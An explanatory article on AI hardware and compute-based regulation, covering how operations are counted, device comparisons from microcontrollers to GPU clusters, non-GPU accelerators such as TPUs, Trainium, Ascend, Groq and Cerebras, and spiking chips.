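# AI on varied hardware: non-GPU chips, small devices and the rules that count compute

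## What AI hardware does and what the law can count

AI hardware is the equipment people use to build and run artificial-intelligence models. Most public discussion concerns the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built for drawing images that also suits the arithmetic of AI, and the data centres where the largest developers run tens of thousands of GPUs. But AI also runs on laptops, phones, and microcontrollers, the small, cheap computers inside cameras and industrial sensors. In the 2020s the European Union and the United States adopted rules that depend on how many arithmetic operations went into a model, how fast a chip is, or how much computing capacity is in one place. To apply these rules, someone has to be able to count these quantities, and the method differs from one kind of machine to another.

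"Compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation the hardware performs on a task, as the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. A company that "buys compute" is buying or renting machines, but a "compute threshold" for models in a law is usually an amount of calculation.

### Parameters, training and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which the model processes a large amount of data and adapts its parameters to it. In simplified terms, each training step for a language model starts with software splitting a stretch of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token. The software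 then measures how far the predictions were from the actual text, works backwards through the model to find which way each parameter should move to reduce the error, and moves all of them slightly. It repeats this with more text, for trillions of tokens.

Inference means running the finished model. It requires only prediction, so the parameters stay fixed. The machine computes a token, adds it to the text so far, and then computes the next one.

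Both activities consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A model stores its parameters in rectangular grids (matrices), and each layer multiplies its input by such a grid. According to the chip designer NVIDIA, nearly all the computation in a neural network consists of "multiplying and summing large grids of numbers". An accelerator is a chip with large blocks of circuitry dedicated to this arithmetic. GPUs are the most common kind, and a neural processing unit (NPU) is a small accelerator inside a phone, laptop or embedded chip.

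### Counting operations

A two-by-two case is enough to show how the counting works:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot5+2\cdot7&1\cdot6+2\cdot8\\3\cdot5+4\cdot7&3\cdot6+4\cdot8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand grid can stand for four parameters and each column of the next grid for one input. Each number in the result takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole product takes eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 operations. Chips, however, multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total that starts at zero, and engineers count each of these "multiply-accumulates" as two operations. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) state this convention in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, a measurement study of language models on phones. By that count, the example takes 16 operations.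 The relative difference between the two counts shrinks quickly as the grids grow. For two grids of 1,000 by 1,000, the totals are 1.999 billion and 2 billion.

The 16 also equals four parameters, times two inputs, times two. This gives the rule of thumb that running a language model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Training takes about three times as many operations, or six per parameter per token, because working backwards through the model takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the guess.

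Where the numbers are floating-point, meaning the chip stores them in a form of scientific notation, each operation is a FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's FLOP/s the reading on the speedometer. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU that runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act.

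Four more properties decide what a chip can do with its speed.

A chip's number format is how many bits it uses to store each number and whether it stores it as an integer or in floating point. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise, so a speed figure means little without its format. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers, and 35 quadrillion with the 4-bit format that it offers for training. The main NPU in a recent phone chip accepts six formats, from 2-bit integers to 16-bit floating point, according to Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief*.

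Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a device. A model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so people who run models on small machines quantise them, i.e. store the parameters in fewer bits.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write per second, limits how fast the chip can generate text for one user, because it has to read nearly every parameter again for each token. Cai and colleagues ran a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters on a Xiaomi 15 phone. The parameters fill about 0.75 GB, and the phone's main processor reads at most 57 to 60 GB per second, so it cannot produce more than about 80 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic is. The highest speed they measured on that processor was 54 tokens per second.

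Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves, and it varies widely even on one chip with one model. The Xiaomi's NPU peaks at about 8 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Running software from Qualcomm, the NPU's manufacturer, it processed a prompt at 1,219 tokens per second, which is about 45 percent of peak if each token takes two operations per parameter. It generated an answer at 20.7 tokens per second, which is under 1 percent of peak.

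### From a microcontroller to a cluster

The table below lists these machines from smallest to largest, using peak speeds for 8-bit numbers where possible, since makers usually rate NPUs that way. For the microcontroller, STMicroelectronics's *STM32N6* lists nearly 300 multiply-accumulate units and a throughput of 600 billion operations per second. This matches 300 units each completing a billion multiply-accumulates per second, with each multiply-accumulate counted as two operations. The throughput is 600 times that of the company's fastest earlier STM32H7 chip, which has no NPU. The microcontroller's bandwidth figure is a rough estimate from its two 64-bit memory connections, and its power figure is calculated from the company's claim of 3 trillion operations per second per watt.

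Cai and colleagues measured the speed and bandwidth of phones themselves. The phone power limits come from *LLM Inference at the Edge*, in which Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested an iPhone 16 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra. The laptop chip is Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, as described in Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite and X2 Elite Extreme*. The memory figures in that row come from two other laptops, a 16 GB one that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested and a 32 GB MacBook Pro that Apple (2026) used for comparison. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin leave out the power of a single GPU, which Tom's Hardware put at roughly 1.8 kilowatts in *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*.

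| Machine | Peak speed (operations per second, 8-bit) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microcontroller (STM32N6) | 6 × 10^11 | 4.2 MB | about 10 GB/s | about 0.2 W, NPU only | STMicroelectronics |
| Phone (Xiaomi 15) | 1.6 × 10^13 | 16 GB | 57–60 GB/s | 10–12 W at most | Cai and colleagues; Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Laptop (Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme) | 8 × 10^13 | 16–32 GB | 228 GB/s | over 50 W | Jon Peddie Research; Tummalapalli and colleagues; Apple |
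| One data-centre GPU (NVIDIA Rubin) | 1.75 × 10^16 | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | about 1,800 W | NVIDIA; Tom's Hardware |
| Cluster of 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 7 × 10^20 | 12 million GB | 800 million GB/s | 100 million W | NVIDIA |

These numbers are useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that makers measure their NPU ratings under differing conditions, and that readers should take them as "rough capability classes". Tummalapalli and colleagues list the Galaxy S24 Ultra's NPU at its rated speed of 45 trillion operations per second. Cai and colleagues measured 16 trillion on a chip one generation newer, using test programs they wrote to approach the hardware's limit. If the table used ratings throughout, the phone would look about three times as fast.

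Even with any reasonable correction to these figures, phones and laptops fall short of the GPU least on memory capacity, which decides whether a model fits. The Rubin GPU has about 1,100 times the phone's speed and over 300 times its bandwidth, but only 18 times its memory. Some desktops already have more memory than the GPU. Apple sells a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB and says it runs models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second is a sixteenth of the GPU's, so it would generate answers far more slowly. The microcontroller, by contrast, falls short most on memory. The GPU has about 29,000 times its speed and about 69,000 times its memory. Even a model with one billion parameters, at 4 bits each, would need over a hundred times the microcontroller's 4.2 MB.

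### Three things a rule can count

A legislator who wants to regulate by compute has three quantities to choose from.

One thing the law can count is the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The count stays the same wherever the model later runs, and nobody can read it from the finished file.

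The law can also count the performance of a single chip. US export controls score chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and the score helps determine whether a seller needs a licence. The rule applies to a chip when it is sold, before anyone knows which models, if any, it will train or run.

The last is the capacity that an operator has installed in one place. US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than a set number of operations per second. It also set a separate reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but it remains the standard example. Heim and Koessler point out that such a rule covers merely possessing infrastructure, which the owner can use for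 training or for serving customers.

Regulators who worry about what a model can do count compute largely because it can be estimated in advance. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, but a developer has to reserve chips and set a schedule before training starts, and can estimate the compute from that plan. Suppose a company books 10,000 Rubin GPUs for sixty days, plans to train with 16-bit numbers and expects 40 percent utilisation. It can multiply the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the training time in seconds and the utilisation to get about 8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the EU figure.

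The total can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. If the same company plans a model of one trillion parameters and 14 trillion tokens of text, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 8.4 × 10^25, close to the first answer. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission, call this the parameter-based method and the first the hardware-based method. They propose checking whether the two agree as one way to verify what a developer declares. They also suggest that the duty to notify should begin when a developer commits the resources for the main training run. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and Heim and Koessler argue that it could also confirm the total without revealing anything proprietary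 about the model.

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its training compute grows, and on the looser tendency of models with lower error to be more capable. They add that cost rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. They also call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and want regulators to use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reaches much the same view, and notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

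### Making a model and running it

Training and inference can happen on different machines, and even on different kinds of machine. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^23 operations. A thousand Rubin GPUs at 40 percent utilisation would finish in three days. The NPU of the Xiaomi 15, running constantly at its 16-bit peak, would need nearly 1,700 years. The phone also lacks the memory, because training stores several extra numbers for every parameter.

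Cai and colleagues ran a finished 7-billion-parameter model on that same phone, in 4-bit form, and it generated between 13 and 14 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes a little over half a minute. It requires about 7 × 10^12 operations, so the training run in this example takes as much compute as about sixty billion answers. Half a billion people asking 120 questions each would use that much. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that for widely used systems, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. But inference can be spread over any number of separate machines, each with its own copy of the model, so none of them has to be large.

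The size of the device a model runs on is poor evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Two models with the same design and number of parameters can differ a thousandfold in training compute and still run at the same speed on the same phone.

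## Data-centre chips other than GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs supply most of the world's AI computing capacity, but Google, Amazon and Huawei also design accelerators, and two smaller firms, Cerebras and Groq, have built chips with quite different designs. All these chips do multiply-accumulates on ordinary digital numbers, unlike experimental chips that compute with spikes, currents or light. They differ mainly in how they get the numbers to the arithmetic circuits. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more time and energy than multiplying it, so designers try either to use each number many times per fetch or to avoid the fetch.

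### How the designs multiply matrices

An NVIDIA GPU contains more than a hundred small processors, each with its own circuits for multiplying small blocks of a matrix. A model's parameters are stored next to the chip in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To multiply two large matrices, the software cuts them into tiles. Each processor copies a pair of tiles from HBM into its small on-chip memory, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total, and moves on to the next pair. When one group of calculations is waiting for data, the processor switches to another group whose data has arrived. The chip schedules this work as it runs, which lets it handle many kinds of program but makes its timing hard to predict.

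Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium instead use a systolic array, a grid of simple cells. Each cell holds one parameter, does one multiply-accumulate per tick of the chip's clock, and passes its numbers to its neighbours. For example, in the two-by-two multiplication from the previous section, the parameters are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the inputs are the columns (5, 7) and (6, 8). The left column of the grid holds 1 above 2, and the right column holds 3 above 4. Inputs travel from left to right, and running totals travel downwards.

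| Tick | Cell holding 1 | Cell holding 2 | Cell holding 3 | Cell holding 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | 3×5 = 15 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 6 + 2×8 = **22** | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The four totals that leave the bottom row are the answer. The array fetched each input once, used it twice, and never wrote a partial total to memory. Trainium's arrays are 128 cells wide, so each input is used in 128 multiplications. The arrays in recent TPUs are 256 cells wide.

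The table also shows that the design wastes capacity when there are few input columns. The four cells could have done 16 operations but did only eight. With a thousand input columns, the same array would take 1,002 ticks and its cells would be busy 99.8 percent of the time. To stay busy, a systolic array needs long streams of inputs and matrices of a suitable size. A matrix 300 columns wide takes two passes through an array 256 columns wide, and most of the array is idle during the second.

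Huawei's Ascend chips use a related block of circuitry that multiplies two 16-by-16 grids in a single clock cycle, or 4,096 multiply-accumulates. Like GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, they keep the model in HBM. Their main handicap is manufacturing. Huawei's Chinese supplier cannot pack transistors as densely as NVIDIA's Taiwanese one (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has about half the speed of NVIDIA's H100 from 2022. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It plans systems of 8,192, while NVIDIA links 72 in a rack at full speed, but the connections in Huawei's systems are slower between chips that are further apart.

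Groq's language processing unit (LPU) holds parameters in SRAM, memory on the chip itself, beside the arithmetic circuits, instead of in HBM. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. According to NVIDIA, which now sells the design as the Groq 3 LPU, each chip has only 500 MB of it, so a rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB. A large model therefore spans many chips, and each token passes through them in turn. According to StorageReview (2026), the LPU also differs from a GPU in having no hardware for choosing the next operation as a program runs. The compiler, the program that translates a model into the chip's instructions, fixes every step in advance, down to the clock cycle.

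Cerebras also keeps data in SRAM, on a far larger chip. Factories normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the middle of the wafer in one piece, a square about 21 centimetres across. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory, for a total of 44 GB. When the chip runs a model, each core holds a small piece of a matrix, multiplies it by inputs from neighbouring cores, and passes the result on. For training, Cerebras keeps the parameters in a separate memory unit and streams them to the wafer one layer at a time, while intermediate results stay on the wafer.

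### The roofline rule

Engineers use a simple formula to work out whether arithmetic or memory will hold a chip back:

$$\text{attainable FLOP/s}=\min\left(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{bandwidth}\times\text{operations per byte}\right)$$

"Operations per byte" is the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. On a graph, the attainable speed rises in a straight line as this number grows, then goes flat at the chip's peak, like the outline of a roof. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends this analysis to customers because a program often cannot reach a chip's listed speed.

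When a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters generates text for one user, it does two operations per parameter. Each parameter takes up one byte, so the model does two operations per byte.

Amazon's current Trainium3 has a peak of 2.52 quadrillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes (TB) per second, according to *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. At two operations per byte, that bandwidth supports 9.8 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.4 percent of the peak. The chip needs 14 milliseconds to read the model's 70 GB, so it cannot generate more than 70 tokens per second.

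The Groq 3 LPU has less than half that peak, 1.2 quadrillion FLOP/s according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference*, but it reads its SRAM at 150 TB per second. The model needs 140 of these chips, and each one reads its 500 megabytes in 3.3 microseconds. A token therefore takes about half a millisecond to pass through all 140, which limits the speed to roughly 2,140 tokens per second. Delays on the links between the chips would lower the real figure, but are unlikely to lower it to 70.

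| Chip | Peak speed (FLOP/s, 8-bit) | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte needed to reach peak | Ceiling for one user (tokens per second) | Share of peak in use on the working chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 1.75 × 10^16 | 22 TB/s | about 795 | 314 | 0.25% |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.52 × 10^15 | 4.9 TB/s | about 510 | 70 | 0.4% |
| Groq 3 LPU (140 chips in turn) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150 TB/s | 8 | 2,140 | 25% |

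The Rubin row uses 3DTested's bandwidth figure. With the 19.2 TB per second from NVIDIA's specifications, used in the previous section's table, the ceiling would be 274 tokens per second.

A measured result points the same way. NVIDIA reports 3,400 tokens per second from a system with LPUs in a benchmark by the firm Artificial Analysis. The model was Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, and the benchmark used contexts of 100,000 tokens. At 8 bits per parameter, one Rubin GPU could read that model about 710 times per second. (Software that guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together can beat such ceilings on any of these chips, and operators can also split a model over several GPUs.)

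The comparison changes when many people use the model at once. A chip can read each parameter once and apply it to every user's next token, so with 100 users it does 200 operations per byte. An LPU's total output stops rising at four users, while Trainium3's rises until about 257. Beyond roughly 122 users, Trainium3 produces more tokens per chip than the LPU, and at its peak about twice as many. The LPU's speed for a single user requires 140 chips for a model that would fit on one Trainium3.

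Reading a prompt resembles serving many users, because all the tokens of the prompt go through each layer together. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) calls GPUs "great" at this step and "so-so" at generating the answer. NVIDIA therefore sells Rubin GPUs to read the prompt together with LPUs to help generate the answer. AWS plans a similar pairing of Trainium3 with Cerebras's wafer, according to a summary on daily.dev. Training also puts thousands of tokens through each layer at once, so a training chip can come much closer to its peak.

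### Which chips have trained leading models

Companies have trained leading AI models on both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Google trained its Gemini models on TPUs, according to its technical reports. Amazon built a cluster of 500,000 Trainium2 chips, called Project Rainier, for the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic uses it to train its Claude models and for other work, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025). Amazon says the cluster is five times larger than the infrastructure behind Anthropic's previous generation of models.

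Ascend's record is more modest, but it includes a training run large enough to matter for regulation. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 1.07 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. According to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Levi Li, 2026), Chinese chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip market, but NVIDIA remains ahead for training the most advanced models.

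Cerebras has trained models on its wafers too, including a family of up to 13 billion parameters that it published in 2023. These were far smaller than the leading models of the time, and the company now sells its systems largely on how fast they generate text. NVIDIA offers the Groq LPU only for inference because the chip has too little memory to train large models. Training in a common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the extra numbers that the training software tracks. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore fill a rack of 256 LPUs, leaving no room for intermediate results.

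This record depends on what developers choose to disclose. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, the research group Epoch AI has found the training hardware of only 38 percent of the closed models in its database of notable models. The same analysis identifies models trained on a mixture of chips, such as Amazon's Nova Pro (Trainium and NVIDIA) and the Chinese model ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Ascend and NVIDIA).

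### The position in late 2026

Google introduced its eighth generation of TPUs in 2026 as two chips with different architectures, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presents both as designs for AI agents. Google has since added two systems, the TPU 8i Max for very long inputs and the TPU 8tx for "secure and confidential inference", according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The 8tx is for inference even though its name shares a "t" with the training chip, so a TPU's name does not reliably indicate its use.

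Amazon is also splitting its line, with a new version of Trainium3 for inference called Trainium3SR. Dotson (2026) covered it on December 1 in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, and Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, treat it as Amazon's entry into the market for very fast responses. Amazon designed an open-weight model, Ergo, for the chip. Together they generate 2,200 tokens per second, according to *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The same article gives Amazon's targets for Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027: ten times the computing speed of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth, and up to 1,152 chips in one tightly linked group.

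In 2025 Amazon promised at least six times Trainium3's speed with 4-bit numbers but only three times with 8-bit numbers. 智东西 treats the new tenfold target as a revision of the sixfold one, so it is probably also a 4-bit figure. If so, the improvement in 8-bit speed would be smaller.

NVIDIA now sells a non-GPU chip, the Groq 3 LPU. The company obtained Groq's technology in December 2025 through a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal (3DTested, *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera*, 2026). The LPU racks are in full production.

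To compare output across makers, Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, it divides each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips sold. Google's seventh-generation TPU, called Ironwood, comes out at about 2.3. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit for shipments in the last quarter of 2025, from which the shares below follow:

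| Chip designer | H100-equivalents shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD (GPUs) | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

By these rough estimates, chips other than GPUs made up about 29 percent of new capacity. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two, and it is least confident in its Amazon figures. The five companies account for the large majority of AI compute, but the total omits smaller makers such as Cerebras.

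Google's share has probably held up or grown since. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it produces for Google in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also finds that the total capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If the total followed that trend, TPUs made up around a quarter of it. Google keeps much of this capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. But outside demand is growing fast. In October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them, and Anthropic's stock-market filing showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

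Huawei is much further behind NVIDIA. Somala and Bye expect it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million from NVIDIA, and expect each Huawei chip to be about a seventh as fast as NVIDIA's B300. They estimate Huawei's total compute output at roughly one twenty-fifth of NVIDIA's, and think Huawei will still be about four years behind in 2030.

### What it takes to move a model between chips

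In principle, a finished model can run on any of these chips, but a developer who changes chips also has to change the compiler, the software that manages the running program, and the network. Neuron Science's *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, which uses Trainium as its case study, explains that the makers of TPUs and Trainium designed the chip and these other parts to fit one another.

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming library that developed around NVIDIA's GPUs. To serve these models on TPUs, developers had relied on TorchAX, which runs PyTorch code through Google's JAX library. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) describes how Google has been replacing TorchAX with TorchTPU, which connects PyTorch to the chip directly.

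Kernels are short routines that each perform one operation, such as a particular kind of matrix multiplication, as fast as the chip allows. A GPU kernel is designed for the number of processors on the chip and the amount of memory beside each, and it will not run on a TPU. Engineers have to write a new one in Pallas, Google's language for the purpose, and choose block sizes that keep the systolic arrays full. SemiAnalysis credits this kind of tuning for its TPU results. When it ran the same model in the same 8-bit format on Ironwood and on NVIDIA's B200 and B300, the TPU delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar.

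A large model also has to be divided among chips, and how well a division works depends on the network connecting them. On 72 GPUs that all communicate at full speed, it hardly matters which chip holds which part, but on a Huawei system with thousands of chips, the parts that exchange the most data need to be close together.

Two chips can give slightly different answers to the same sum if they add the numbers in a different order. A common 16-bit format holds only eight significant binary digits, so it can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding 1 again gives 256, because the chip rounds each result down. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. Accelerators usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where such errors are far smaller, but a chip that adds up its products in blocks of 128 will still round differently from one that uses blocks of 16. The difference occasionally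 changes a word during inference. In training it feeds into every later step, so two runs of the same program on different chips end with different parameters. Developers check that both runs give equally good results and do not expect the parameters to match.

Mismatches in numerical precision occasionally cause serious errors. Anthropic, which serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, described one case in September 2025. The TPU compiler had carried out some steps in 16 bits and others in 32, so different parts of the program identified different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best one. The engineers' first fix exposed a second compiler fault, which gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes.

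The largest developers are using TPUs despite the work of moving their software to them. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as TPU customers and reports that Google is working with the maintainers of PyTorch and of the main programs for serving models. Smaller companies can then use kernels that others have written instead of writing their own.

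### Peak speed and useful work

The number of operations it takes to train a given model hardly depends on the chip. Pangu Ultra's total of 1.07 × 10^25 is calculated from its parameters and tokens, and would be the same on TPUs. The hardware-based method is more prone to error because it needs the chips' utilisation, and developers report quite different values. Google reported 46 percent for its PaLM model on 6,144 TPUs in 2022, and Meta reported between 38 and 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model on H100 GPUs. Huawei reported 30 percent for a later Pangu model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Part of the gap is due to the models, since the later Pangu activates only some of its parameters for each token, which makes high utilisation harder to reach. Still, if two clusters with the same peak speed ran for the same number of days, one could contribute about 50 percent more operations to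 a model than the other. A regulator who assumed 40 percent everywhere would overstate one and understate the other, and the problem grows when a developer trains on several kinds of chip.

Peak speed is an even worse guide to performance in inference. Epoch AI warns that its H100-equivalents are most accurate for training. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) presents an index, built for Epoch AI, that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the peak 8-bit speed of the same stock of chips grew only 2.6-fold. Even with a better index, no one chip is best for every job. *TEAS Bench* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, quotes researchers behind a benchmark as saying that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same".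 The benchmark, which EPCC helped to build, covers NVIDIA and AMD GPUs as well as chips from the newcomers Cerebras and Tenstorrent.

A rule that counts installed capacity by peak speed would overstate the LPU's usefulness for training and understate its speed at generating text for a single user. A rack of 256 LPUs has a peak speed of about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as 155 H100s. Those H100s could train a model with tens of billions of parameters, but the rack lacks the memory to train one with even 10 billion. For a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model, an H100 can generate at most about 48 tokens per second, while the rack's limit is more than forty times higher.

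## Chips that compute with spikes, currents or light

The chips described so far all multiply and add digital numbers in a fixed pattern, so an engineer can calculate the number of operations from the size of the matrices. Three families of experimental chip work differently. Spiking chips send short pulses between artificial neurons, analogue arrays do arithmetic with electric currents, and optical chips compute with light. Researchers have built working examples of all three. Some writers on AI policy argue that rules based on counting operations cannot apply to them.

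### Spiking chips

A spiking neural network loosely imitates the brain. Its artificial neurons receive spikes, which are brief signals from a sensor or from other neurons, and each neuron keeps a running total. When a spike arrives over a connection, called a synapse, the chip adds that connection's weight to the receiving neuron's total. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike to every neuron it connects to and resetting its total. The output is also a pattern of spikes. In an image classifier, for example, the output neuron that fires most often can indicate the answer.

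Intel's research chip Loihi 2 holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, and the largest Loihi 2 system connects 1,152 chips. Each core stores the weights of its neurons' incoming connections next to its arithmetic circuits, according to *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026). A spike on this chip can carry a whole number, which the core multiplies by each weight before adding the products.

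SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, does the same job in software, using 152 small processors of the kind found in microcontrollers. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) explain that a timer wakes the processors at each time step, typically every millisecond. Each processor takes the spikes that arrived during the previous step, looks up which of its neurons they should reach, and adds the weights. It then updates its neurons and sends out any new spikes.

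The usual unit of work is the synaptic operation, which is one spike passing through one connection. Suppose a network has a million neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each neuron fires ten times a second. The chip then performs 10^6 × 10^3 × 10 = 10^10 synaptic operations per second. If it instead computed every connection 1,000 times a second, it would perform 10^12 multiply-adds, a hundred times as many. The spiking network needs fewer operations because only one neuron in a hundred fires in any given millisecond, and it would lose this advantage if every neuron fired every millisecond.

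The arithmetic in a synaptic operation depends on the kind of spike. A plain spike has no value to multiply, so it requires only one addition. A Loihi 2 spike that carries a number requires a multiplication and an addition, and Timcheck and colleagues treat a synaptic operation as equal to a multiply-accumulate. The network above therefore does between 1 × 10^10 and 2 × 10^10 ordinary operations per second.

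This count leaves out neuron updates, which the chip performs for every neuron at every step, even those that received no input. The simulator *SpikeBill* (2026) lists energy use for the first Loihi chip of 24 trillionths of a joule per synaptic event and 51 trillionths per neuron update. At those rates, the example network would use 0.24 watts on its synapses and 0.05 watts on updates. If its neurons fired only once a second, the updates would use about twice as much energy as the synapses. Sending the spikes between cores uses additional energy in both cases.

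One chip can also have two very different speed ratings. SpiNNaker2's circuits for ordinary matrix multiplication reach 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second. When its processors simulate a spiking network, the chip handles about 1.8 billion synaptic events per second, 2,500 times fewer. A rule that limited chip speed would have to specify which figure the limit applied to.

### Language models on spiking chips

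Language models are hard to run efficiently on spiking chips because most of the numbers inside them are not zero, which leaves the chips little work to skip. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-parameter model whose main weights are all −1, 0 or +1, up to a scaling factor. From a preliminary implementation, they estimated that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens per second, using 0.4 joules per token. Two models of similar size on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for robots and cameras, generated about 15 tokens per second, using 0.7 to 0.8 joules per token.

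However, Qwen2, one of the models on the Jetson, averaged 51 percent across six tests of reasoning and common sense, while the model for Loihi averaged about 40 percent. The Jetson models also used 16-bit floating-point numbers, while the Loihi model used 8-bit weights.

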